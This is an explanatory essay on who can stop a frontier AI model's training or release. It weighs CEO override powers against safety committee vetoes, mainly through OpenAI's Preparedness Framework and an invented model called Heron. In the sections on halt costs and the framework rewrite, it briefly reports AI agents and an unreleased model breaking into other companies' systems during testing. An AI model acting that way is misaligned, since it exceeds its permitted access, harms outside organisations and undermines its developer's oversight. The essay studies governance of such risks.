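# CEO Override Powers and Internal Safety Committees at AI Developers

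## How an AI developer decides to stop a model

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a set of rules about which model abilities they regard as dangerous and what they must have in place before they continue training a model or let anyone use it. These abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer systems without a person's help. A safety halt occurs when a developer stops or delays the training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons.

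Companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include conditions under which the company will withhold a release, and eight include conditions under which it will stop developing a model. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable.

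Someone inside the company has to make that finding. At most companies whose frameworks name the decision-maker, it is an executive or a small group of executives, usually advised by a committee.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron. The company and the model are invented, but the steps come from real frameworks.

Four parties matter in the decision to stop a model. An evaluation team runs the tests. An advisory body, here a committee of senior staff who mostly work on safety and security, reads the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive then decides and is not bound by that recommendation. The board of directors oversees the company and can hire and fire the chief executive.

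Testing starts well before training ends. Naver, a South Korean developer, aims to test every three months, while Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements. Heron's evaluation team takes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and tests it on hacking tasks. To find the most that Heron could do for a malicious user, the team uses a copy that almost never refuses a request and gives it the best tools available. OpenAI follows this practice under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its developer has finished testing it. If the team misses a dangerous ability, nobody later in the process will have a reason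 to stop the model.

The developer then compares the model with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must add stronger safeguards or stop. Heron's developer has copied two thresholds from OpenAI. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. At High, the developer needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and must halt further development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

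The evaluation team agreed in advance that solving 12 of its 20 hardest tasks would point to Critical. Heron solves 11. The advisory body can now find that Heron has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation with outside experts. Some companies give themselves less discretion. One of xAI's release criteria is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and gives flexibility as its reason. A numerical threshold is harder to dispute, but a company can meet it on a test that measures the wrong thing.

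Suppose the committee orders another week of tests and settles on High. Training continues, and the work shifts to safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from the model. The developer can train Heron to refuse requests for help with attacks, monitor what users do with it, reserve its most advanced hacking abilities for vetted customers, and tighten security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). The team should state how it will test each safeguard and what result would be good enough.

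Safeguards seldom work completely. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks. About one request in twelve therefore got through, and whether this is tolerable depends on what the other safeguards catch. The risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. No formula produces it, so two careful people could read the same file and disagree about it. OpenAI's committee, for instance, weighs how capable the model is, how the harm might come about, how well the safeguards performed, and how much danger other companies' models already pose.

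Heron's advisory body thinks the monitoring is not ready. It recommends waiting four weeks or, failing that, releasing Heron only to a small group of vetted testers.

The file then goes to the chief executive, who can release the model, release it in restricted form, or wait. Real companies differ in who makes this decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates makes it. Microsoft gives it to the executive officers in charge of AI governance, and Cohere's chief executive has delegated it to the chief scientist. At Naver, the board or its risk management committee decides.

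Suppose Heron's chief executive waits, and the model is released a month late. Heron can still stop it after release. If users find a way around the refusals, the company can block certain answers, restrict access, or withdraw the model. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if quicker fixes could not reduce the risk, the company would, as a last resort, replace the model with a less capable one. These measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines. Once it has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, so the release decision is its last real chance to stop the model.

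### Who can say no

People often say that a committee "signs off" on a model, which can mean that it holds any of several quite different powers. The four-week recommendation discussed earlier is an example.

The committee's recommendation to wait four weeks before releasing Heron is advice. The chief executive may have to read it but can still release Heron the same afternoon. The decision right is the authority to settle the matter, and here the chief executive holds it, so Heron is released only when the chief executive approves. A veto is the power to block a decision that someone else wants to make. If the release also needed the head of security's approval, the head of security could block it even if the chief executive wanted to proceed. An override happens when an executive proceeds against the advisory body's recommendation, or without one, as when the chief executive reads the committee's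 advice and launches Heron on Tuesday anyway. Reversal power lets a board or board committee undo the executive's decision after it is made, as when the directors order Heron offline on Thursday.

Advice that an executive usually follows can look exactly like a veto. Suppose Heron's chief executive has accepted all twenty recommendations the committee has made over three years. An outsider with only that record could not tell whether the committee has a veto or only advises. The difference would appear if the committee opposed a launch that the company badly wanted. An advisory committee would have to persuade the chief executive not to launch, whereas a veto would block the launch until the chief executive persuaded the committee.

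The two powers also differ in that an unfinished review blocks a model's release if the committee has a veto, but not if it is only advisory. OpenAI states in its framework that its advisory group has no ability to "filibuster". A chief executive who has never overruled the committee may hesitate to be seen doing so for the first time, but that hesitation is a much weaker protection than a required approval.

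Companies can also divide the authority to make this decision. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes rules, adopted in October 2024, under which the report on a model's capabilities went to both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. If two such people must agree before a model is released, each has a veto in practice, but if one has the final say, the other is only an adviser.

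Directors with the power to reverse decisions can use it only on decisions they know about. They depend on an escalation path, the route by which staff concerns reach someone with the power to act. Say an engineer discovers that Heron's monitoring misses attacks written in French. The engineer tells a manager, the manager tells the head of the committee, and the committee tells the chief executive, who decides that the problem can wait. Unless there is another route, the board never hears of it. Even directors who do hear may hold back. Writing about OpenAI and Anthropic in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that having the legal right to intervene doesn't mean using it.

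### What a halt stops and what it costs

A developer can stop a model from reaching customers, stop its own staff from using it, or stop training it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The stage at which a developer halts a model affects how much revenue and market position it loses and how many of its resources sit idle.

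If the company halts Heron's release, it earns nothing from a model it has already paid to build. Customers who wanted the new model may go to a competitor that has one ready, and some will not come back. Competitors may not halt when the company does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work over safety concerns while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Falling behind is especially harmful when a company is about to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two could end up on different release schedules just as both were preparing to do so.

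Customers do not notice a halt on internal use, but it disrupts the work of the company's own researchers and engineers, who may have been using Heron to write code and run experiments. It also slows other work at the company, including work on the next model, by an amount that is hard to measure. There is still a good case for this kind of halt, because a model that can break into computer systems can do so from inside the company before any outsider has used it. California's law accordingly covers the decision to use a model extensively inside the company as well as the decision to release it.

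When a developer halts training, expensive chips sit idle or go to less valuable work, and every later step is delayed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that a pause in Astra's development could delay any release that followed. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that meeting the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Work on customer products continued meanwhile, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, so the pause did not cut off the company's income.

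A chief executive who agrees to a two-week halt may also be agreeing to permanently higher monitoring costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

A halt also hurts several groups, who will press the chief executive to end it. Sales staff and investors want the release, researchers want their tools back, and data centre managers want the chips in use.

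### Six ways a halt can fail

When Heron's committee recommended four more weeks, the chief executive accepted and the halt stayed in place. It could have failed in at least six ways.

1. The chief executive overrules it. The committee says wait, and Heron launches on Tuesday.
2. Someone skips the committee. A product manager classes Heron as a minor update to an older model, so nobody sends it for review.
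3. Someone rushes the review. The committee gets four days for tests that need three weeks, and it reports no serious danger because it has not had time to find any.
4. Someone reinterprets the rule. The Critical threshold applies to a model that works without human help. A tester once gave Heron a hint, and the company decides that this counts as help. The wording of the rule has not changed, but Heron now falls safely below it.
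5. The company rewrites the rule. It raises the threshold, or drops the whole category of risk from its framework. Developers revise these documents often: METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Frequent revision is no proof of bad faith, because tests improve and old rules go stale. Still, a rule that a company can change within a few weeks is a poor barrier against that same company.
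6. The company replaces the reviewers. The members who wanted to wait reach the end of their terms, and the chief executive appoints people who see things differently.

Only the first of these is an open override, and it probably leaves the clearest record, since the committee's recommendation is on file and the decision contradicts it. The others can happen without anyone saying no to the committee. Giving the committee a veto would deal with the first and perhaps the second, but it would do much less about a committee that interprets the threshold leniently or one whose members owe their seats to the chief executive. A committee can also be too cautious and hold back a model that security staff elsewhere need to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

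Does an executive's final say make these stops unreliable? Or does someone have to hold it?

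## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the CEO decides

OpenAI openly gives the final say to its chief executive. It published a "beta" of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. In both, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of senior staff from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive then decides, and the board of directors oversees the chief executive and can reverse the decision. In the 2025 version, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) handles much of the board's role. The SSC gained its own power to halt a release under a settlement later that year.

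### Appendix B, clause by clause

The rules on who decides fill one page near the back of the 2025 document.

OpenAI defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. One person can therefore approve or reject the SAG's recommendations alone, though the term may suggest a group of executives.

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate as well. The chair makes the SAG's final decisions, so a chief executive who picks the chair has a good deal of influence over what the group recommends, even if other members disagree. The appendix has no rule on whether leadership may remove a member mid-term.

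Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to release a model and whether to accept any residual risk. The recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) are supposed to inform these decisions, but the chief executive doesn't have to answer them in writing. OpenAI promises to record the SAG's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for each major release, but it could do both without telling the public that the SAG had objected. Leadership also decides how much money and staff the safety work gets.

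The bluntest clause allows leadership to "make decisions without the SAG's participation", so the SAG cannot "filibuster", a term from the US Senate, where a minority can block a vote by refusing to end the debate. OpenAI attaches no conditions to the clause, so the chief executive need not show that the matter is urgent or that the SAG has had a fair chance to finish. The clause can't be only for emergencies, because the appendix has a separate fast track for those, in which the SAG reviews a case urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. The clause can also serve safety, since it lets the chief executive shut down a misbehaving model without convening anyone.

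The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". The appendix does not require the company to wait between the chief executive's decision and the launch, so the board's reversal may come after the launch.

The last of these rules covers changes to the framework itself. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary process. The chief executive therefore also decides whether to change the rules meant to constrain their own decisions, though the board can reverse that choice too.

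Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI makes a firmer commitment that the safeguards it requires at High and at Critical must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On paper this binds the chief executive as much as anyone, but "sufficiently" has no numerical threshold. In the invented case of Heron, the committee thought the model's monitoring needed four more weeks. A chief executive working under OpenAI's rules could read the same file, conclude that the monitoring is good enough, accept the residual risk and launch. That would overrule the committee without breaking the rule, because the chief executive is entitled to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

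The SAG has some authority of its own. It approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm, and decides when a model that may be nearing Critical needs a deeper investigation. It also makes the final decision when people disagree about whether the framework covers a model. That power could matter a lot, since a model outside the framework never gets a review. It is hard to say how far this power would constrain a determined chief executive, given the clause on deciding without the SAG.

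### What the SAG can recommend

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reads a report on its safeguards. If the SAG is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it can recommend release. It can also ask for more evidence that they work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release, such as a smaller group of users.

The list does not include a flat recommendation against releasing a model. The closest option is a finding that the safeguards fall short, and even then OpenAI frames the SAG's task as describing what would make the release acceptable. If no available safeguard would be enough, the SAG could presumably say so, and the model would have to wait.

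OpenAI also asks the SAG to "strive" to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive", so long as they still deal with the risk. There is a decent case for this, since people will soon ignore a committee that demands a full stop whenever it is worried, and restricting one dangerous feature may protect people just as well as shelving the whole model. Before asking for the four weeks in Heron's case, the committee would have to consider whether release to vetted testers would deal with the risk.

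The drawback is that the duty makes the committee weigh the company's convenience before the chief executive sees the file. Suppose five of Heron's reviewers privately want a month's delay but recommend a restricted release because it is less disruptive. If the chief executive accepts, the record will show unanimous agreement, and no one will count the decision as an override.

### If a rival releases first

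In 2025 OpenAI added a rule for the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, the company promised that it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It must also meet these conditions:

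- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Suppose Heron's developer requires the model's safeguards to stop 95 of every 100 attempts to use it for hacking. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. Attackers can switch to the rival's model, so holding Heron to 95 now prevents less harm. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Heron's developer could lower its requirement to 70 if it judged that this would make the world no more dangerous and announced the change, but it could not go down to 50. If a third company later released a similar model that stopped only 20, Heron's developer could consider going lower again. The least careful company in the field ends up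 setting the minimum, and only the condition about overall risk limits how far that minimum can fall.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, partly defended the rule. He argued that if everyone agrees on which abilities are dangerous, a company that releases recklessly gains less by going first, because it invites its competitors to follow. He especially liked the public acknowledgement, and wanted OpenAI to also name the other company and explain what that company had done. He also saw that two companies could each call the other reckless. To address this, he proposed requiring that OpenAI's model be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections include everything the rival has and more, with a trusted third party to check. Without something like this, OpenAI itself decides whether it has met its own conditions.

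A rival's release can also lower the standard for safeguards in an ordinary review. When the SAG assesses safeguards, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless release elsewhere could therefore make Heron look safer by comparison without anyone invoking the special rule, and OpenAI would have no duty to announce that this had happened.

### What changed after December 2023

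The chief executive already had this authority under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which made leadership the "default decision-maker on all decisions", did not allow the SAG to filibuster, and let the board reverse a decision. Most of the changes since then concern what reaches the board and how the limits work.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
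| Who receives the SAG's recommendation | Leadership, with a copy to the board | Leadership |
| Regular risk reports | Monthly, to the SAG, leadership and the board | No schedule |
| The board's access to documents | Receives them without having to ask | The SSC has "visibility" and can require reports |
| Limit on release | Risk score of "medium" or lower with safeguards in place | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
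| Limit on further development | Risk score of "high" or lower with safeguards in place | At Critical, the same test applies during development; OpenAI halts until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Deprioritized |
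| Rival's release without safeguards | No rule | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions |
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive or delegate |
| Reversal | Board | Board |

The change that affects overrides most directly is the end of automatic reports to the board. When OpenAI announced the first version of the framework, it said the SAG would send its reports "concurrently to leadership and the board of directors", as quoted by Cyber Daily. Directors would have learned of an objection at the same time as the chief executive, before any response to it. Under the 2025 text, the recommendation goes to leadership, and the directors can ask for it. They may well see everything in practice, but OpenAI no longer promises this, and a director who doesn't know that the SAG objected has no particular reason to ask.

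In the 2023 version, OpenAI also recognized that a pause in development or release might be necessary as a "last resort". It has since dropped that statement from its description of the SAG's duties but kept the one about being non-disruptive. OpenAI also dropped the yearly drills, which were partly meant to test how the company would respond under "the pressures of our business or our culture". It says it prefers to test its safeguards continuously.

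It is less clear that replacing the risk scores weakened the framework. Mowshowitz called the change "a rather large retreat" but conceded that it altered little in practice, because under both versions OpenAI could release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought the risk down. OpenAI also had a technical reason for the change: the old system involved rerunning the same tests with the model's safeguards switched on, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a reassuring score, but that score is little evidence of what happens when a determined attacker gets around the refusals. The 2025 version requires separate evidence for each safeguard, which seems better. The drawback is that "medium" had a written definition for every category of risk, which outsiders could hold OpenAI to, while the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", leaves much more to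 the judgment of whoever is deciding.

OpenAI's list of changes covers the drills and the rival-release rule. It describes the changes to decision-making as a move to "clarify the governance process", but omits that the board no longer gets automatic copies or has a say in appointments, and that the promise of outside audits is weaker. Mowshowitz warned his readers not to rely on the list. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He cited a dropped promise to test versions of a model that someone has trained further for a dangerous task.

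### Who sits on the SAG

OpenAI does not name the SAG's members in either version of the framework. In April 2025, a company spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". If she served the usual year, her term ended in early 2026. She appears to be the latest chair whose name is public.

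Her appointment came during a reorganization. In 2023 a separate Preparedness team ran the tests, wrote the monthly reports and could bring cases to the SAG. Its first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI. According to the spokesperson, the company then spread the team's work across several groups and put all governance under the SAG. The 2025 appendix accordingly gives the Preparedness team no role.

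The secrecy makes it hard to judge how independent the group is. Security specialists with no product to ship would probably give different advice from product managers. OpenAI's description of the group as an "internal, cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders" could fit either. Even from inside the company, the process was hard to follow for one former employee, who told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had done it.

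Employees can request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. In 2023, OpenAI said the reports and decisions themselves would be visible inside the company, with redactions.

### Who answers to the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers less extreme harms than the Preparedness Framework. Its threshold for severe harm is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older document's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

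Its short section on responsibility assigns that responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the European code of practice. The Irish company's board of directors oversees the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for detail on how it decides to release a model.

The chief executive therefore still decides. California requires OpenAI to follow the framework it publishes, but that duty probably would not prevent an override, because OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to overrule the SAG. The company has ruled out releasing a model while conceding that the risk is above an acceptable level. It must also write down why it finds the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. A chief executive who overruled the SAG would therefore have to leave a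 written case for doing so, which is more than Appendix B alone requires. The Irish board's role is less clear, because OpenAI describes it as oversight and does not specify a power to stop anything.

OpenAI has stricter rules for changing this document than for changing the Preparedness Framework. Its legal department runs the process. Important changes go before both the SSC and the Irish board, though neither has to approve them first, and the company has to publish them with its reasons within 30 days.

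### The rewrite that has not appeared

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, looked close to the Critical threshold for hacking. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios) and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) both described a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI gave no date for the new version and did not say who would make decisions under it.

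As of early December 2026, the new version does not seem to have come out. OpenAI used the April 2025 rules when it designated Astra its first Critical model on September 1. At the end of that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework". The clauses in Appendix B therefore remain unchanged.

This is awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, noted at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to that level. OpenAI had not promised the update, and it did describe stronger safeguards for Astra when it designated the model Critical. But it was still working out the rules for its most dangerous category of model when it already had one.

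The September document suggests where the rewrite may be heading. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. If the new version follows Appendix B, the chief executive will decide whether to accept those arguments.

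An unfinished review by the SAG does not stop work under Appendix B, but one rule from August works differently. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

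OpenAI doesn't argue at length in either version for giving the decision to the chief executive rather than to someone else, and its stated reasons are practical. OpenAI (2023) created the SAG to help leadership and the board prepare "for the safety decisions they need to make", which assumes the decisions are theirs. It wanted a dedicated team doing the research, advisers with varied expertise, and one final decision-maker whom the board could overrule. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the group's purpose as "structured oversight and decision making". The one-year terms are meant to balance experience with fresh views. By 2025 the company was releasing models more often than before, which makes a review with no time limit more disruptive.

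The most detailed criticism comes from *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). The paper classifies each provision by how strongly it pushes a given person to act, from allowing an action to encouraging, requesting or demanding it. It finds that the framework requests some safety measures and demands none. The framework allows the chief executive to bypass risk evaluations and to reject the SAG's recommendations, and it requests that the chief executive account for this to the SSC. The paper concludes that a policy with such an override "is not a reliable safety policy".

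I would trust their reading of the clauses more than that conclusion.

 

Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could ever require anything, and California law now gives some legal force to what a developer publishes. They also thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was co-leading the SSC, when he had left it in September 2024. The board's oversight is therefore more independent than they assumed, though the clauses do permit what they describe.

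Mowshowitz reached much the same view of who decides: "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." He credited OpenAI with being candid about this, which he thought much better than pretending to make commitments. He put little faith in the board's power to reverse decisions, given what happened when an earlier board fired Altman in 2023. He proposed instead that the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board each be able to veto a release or a training run.

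Suppose, as a made-up example, that each party judges independently, catches half of all dangerous releases and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. With one decision-maker, half the dangerous releases get through. If any of four parties can veto a release, only about 6% do, but the company also blocks about 19% of its safe releases. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the dangerous releases are, and it looks worthwhile for harms on the scale the framework covers.

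Real vetoes would not be independent, however. All four parties would read much the same evidence, so a test that missed a dangerous ability would mislead them all. And as long as the chief executive appoints the SAG and decides what resources the safety work gets, two of the other three parties would depend on the chief executive.

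## The argument that an override weakens a safety halt

The argument against letting a chief executive overrule a safety committee has four premises:

1. A safety halt matters most when delay is expensive.
2. The chief executive bears much of the cost of delay and little of the harm to people outside the company.
3. Anyone who can overrule a halt will do so once it costs enough.
4. A committee that expects to be overruled softens its advice.

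If all four are true, a halt will hold when delay matters little to the company but not when the company badly wants to launch. These failures may not show up as overrides, because the committee will have learned not to object.

### Expensive delays and false alarms

Almost any company will agree to a halt that doesn't disrupt its plans. If a hypothetical model, Heron, isn't due for release until spring, the company's chief executive can easily give the committee four more weeks in January. The committee's advice makes a difference only when the company would otherwise have launched. Dangerous models also tend to be valuable, since customers will pay for a model that is good enough at finding software flaws to worry the committee.

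The cost of a delay can affect the safety evidence as well as the chief executive's decision. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that, because a pause would be so costly, the people involved have strong incentives to find the safety measures adequate. The people who build a model often test it too, and they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. The evidence that reaches the chief executive may therefore leave out bad news.

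An expensive halt may, however, be a mistake. Suppose a committee reviews 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It objects to 8 of the dangerous ones and to 19 of the 190 safe ones. Of its 27 objections, 19 are false alarms, so a chief executive who overruled every one would be right about 70% of the time, but would also release eight dangerous models that the committee had caught. If each could contribute to thousands of deaths, preventing their release is worth 19 needless delays. But an executive who has watched several alarms come to nothing will probably, and understandably, take the next one less seriously.

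### Who pays for delay and who pays for harm

When a launch slips, the chief executive has to explain the lost revenue to investors and may lose their job. If the launch goes ahead and someone uses the model to attack a hospital network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on others an externality. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, a paper on authority inside organisations, concludes that control should go to whichever party has the most at stake. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, that party would be the public, who aren't part of the organisation.

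Companies can lose money through lawsuits and damage to their reputations when they cause harm, but this probably does more to prevent embarrassing releases than catastrophic ones. Schuett notes that Alphabet's share price fell 9%, or about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Few delays would cost that much. But everyone saw those mistakes and knew whose chatbot had made them. A hacker who uses Heron may never be caught, and if they are, the company can argue that a rival's model would have helped just as much. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, which limits the deterrent for the largest harms.

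Executives may also care about the public for its own sake. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow capability gains in their most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) treats such statements as sincere, which seems fair.

Sincere concern does not always lead a chief executive to favour a halt, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues also report that the companies' leaders said none of them could slow down alone. A chief executive who expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model next week will think halting prevents little harm, however much they care about the victims. One who believes their own company is the most careful in the field may think delay is dangerous, because it lets a less careful company take the lead.

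### Whether someone needs the last word

The premise that anyone who can overrule a halt eventually will is too strong if it means that executives consider only the losses from a delay. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists ways to make an override painful even when the committee has no legal power. Committee members can publish their advice or resign, and employees can threaten to leave, which is a serious threat to a company that struggles to hire. When the taser maker Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, nine of the board's eleven members publicly resigned. A chief executive might well decide that launching Heron four weeks early isn't worth risking similar resignations.

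Removing the override from the written rules might also change less than it seems to. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and so can delegate only informally, through an understanding that both sides have reason to keep. If that is right, a rule that the committee's "no" is final is only about as reliable as the chief executive's reputation for honouring it. This argument is slightly overstated for AI companies, whose boards can bind a chief executive, but it fits better where the chief executive can replace the committee's members.

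Another objection is that one person has to be accountable for the decision. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for risk among several executives, because this can dilute it. It also cites a common complaint about layers of oversight, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Having a committee doesn't solve this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 90% for having a risk committee of senior managers but 0% for naming an owner for each key risk.

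This is a good reason for one person to answer for a release, but a weaker reason to let that person cancel everyone else's objections. Heron could let only its chief executive approve a launch and still let the head of security block it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for people who can say no as well as a named person who answers for saying yes. The company would also need to name someone who answers for wrongly blocking a release, since otherwise a security chief who blocks a harmless and useful model may never have to justify the decision.

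### Softened advice

Suppose Heron's committee thinks the monitoring needs ten more weeks but expects the chief executive to accept no more than seven. Many sensible people in its position would ask for seven and get most of what they want, rather than ask for ten and be overruled.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier write that the influence of a committee of employees depends on good relations with management or the board, either of which can disband it, and that its members have little protection if they argue for unpopular measures.

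A veto wouldn't necessarily make committee members bolder, because their pay and promotion might still depend on the people who want to launch. In his review of criticisms of risk management in finance, Schuett reports that risk staff often work too closely with the people chasing profits, adopt their attitudes, or lack the skills to challenge them. A committee with these problems would approve Heron whether or not it had a veto. A veto would also give product managers more reason to get friendly people appointed to the committee.

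Some advisers might speak more freely without a veto, because raising a concern wouldn't automatically cost the company millions of dollars a week. The possibility of an override probably softens some committees' advice, but who hires and pays the members may matter at least as much.

### The commitment problem

An override can weaken a halt even if the chief executive is honest and cares about the public, because a promise made sincerely can become unattractive to keep when the time comes. Economists call this the commitment problem, or time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic account.

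One of their examples is a flood plain. A government doesn't want anyone to build there, so it says it will not pay for dams and levees. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that once the houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. It made the best choice available at that point and still got the result it had wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have worked better.

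The mathematical argument has two periods. In the first, people act partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. If the government waits until the second period to pick the best policy, people have already acted, and it ignores how their expectations of that policy shaped what they did. Kydland and Prescott show that picking the best policy at each moment gives the best overall result only if expectations didn't affect people's earlier actions, or if changing those actions wouldn't have affected the outcome.

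Something similar could happen with Heron. The sales team expects the chief executive to overrule the committee if a launch date is at risk, so it promises the model to customers in March. Other managers sign contracts for computing power on the same assumption. When the committee objects in February, a delay would break those promises and leave chips idle, and even a public-spirited chief executive may decide that launching is the lesser evil. If everyone had known that the objection would stand, nobody would have promised March, and waiting would have done much less damage. Real commitments are very large. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

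The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), published when Kydland and Prescott won the economics prize, stresses that the problem can arise even when policymakers and citizens want the same things. In its main example, a government promises low inflation, and workers accept small pay rises because they believe it. The government is then tempted to let inflation rise to reduce unemployment for a while. Once workers and employers understand this temptation, they stop believing the promise and agree on larger pay rises, so the country gets high inflation with no fall in unemployment.

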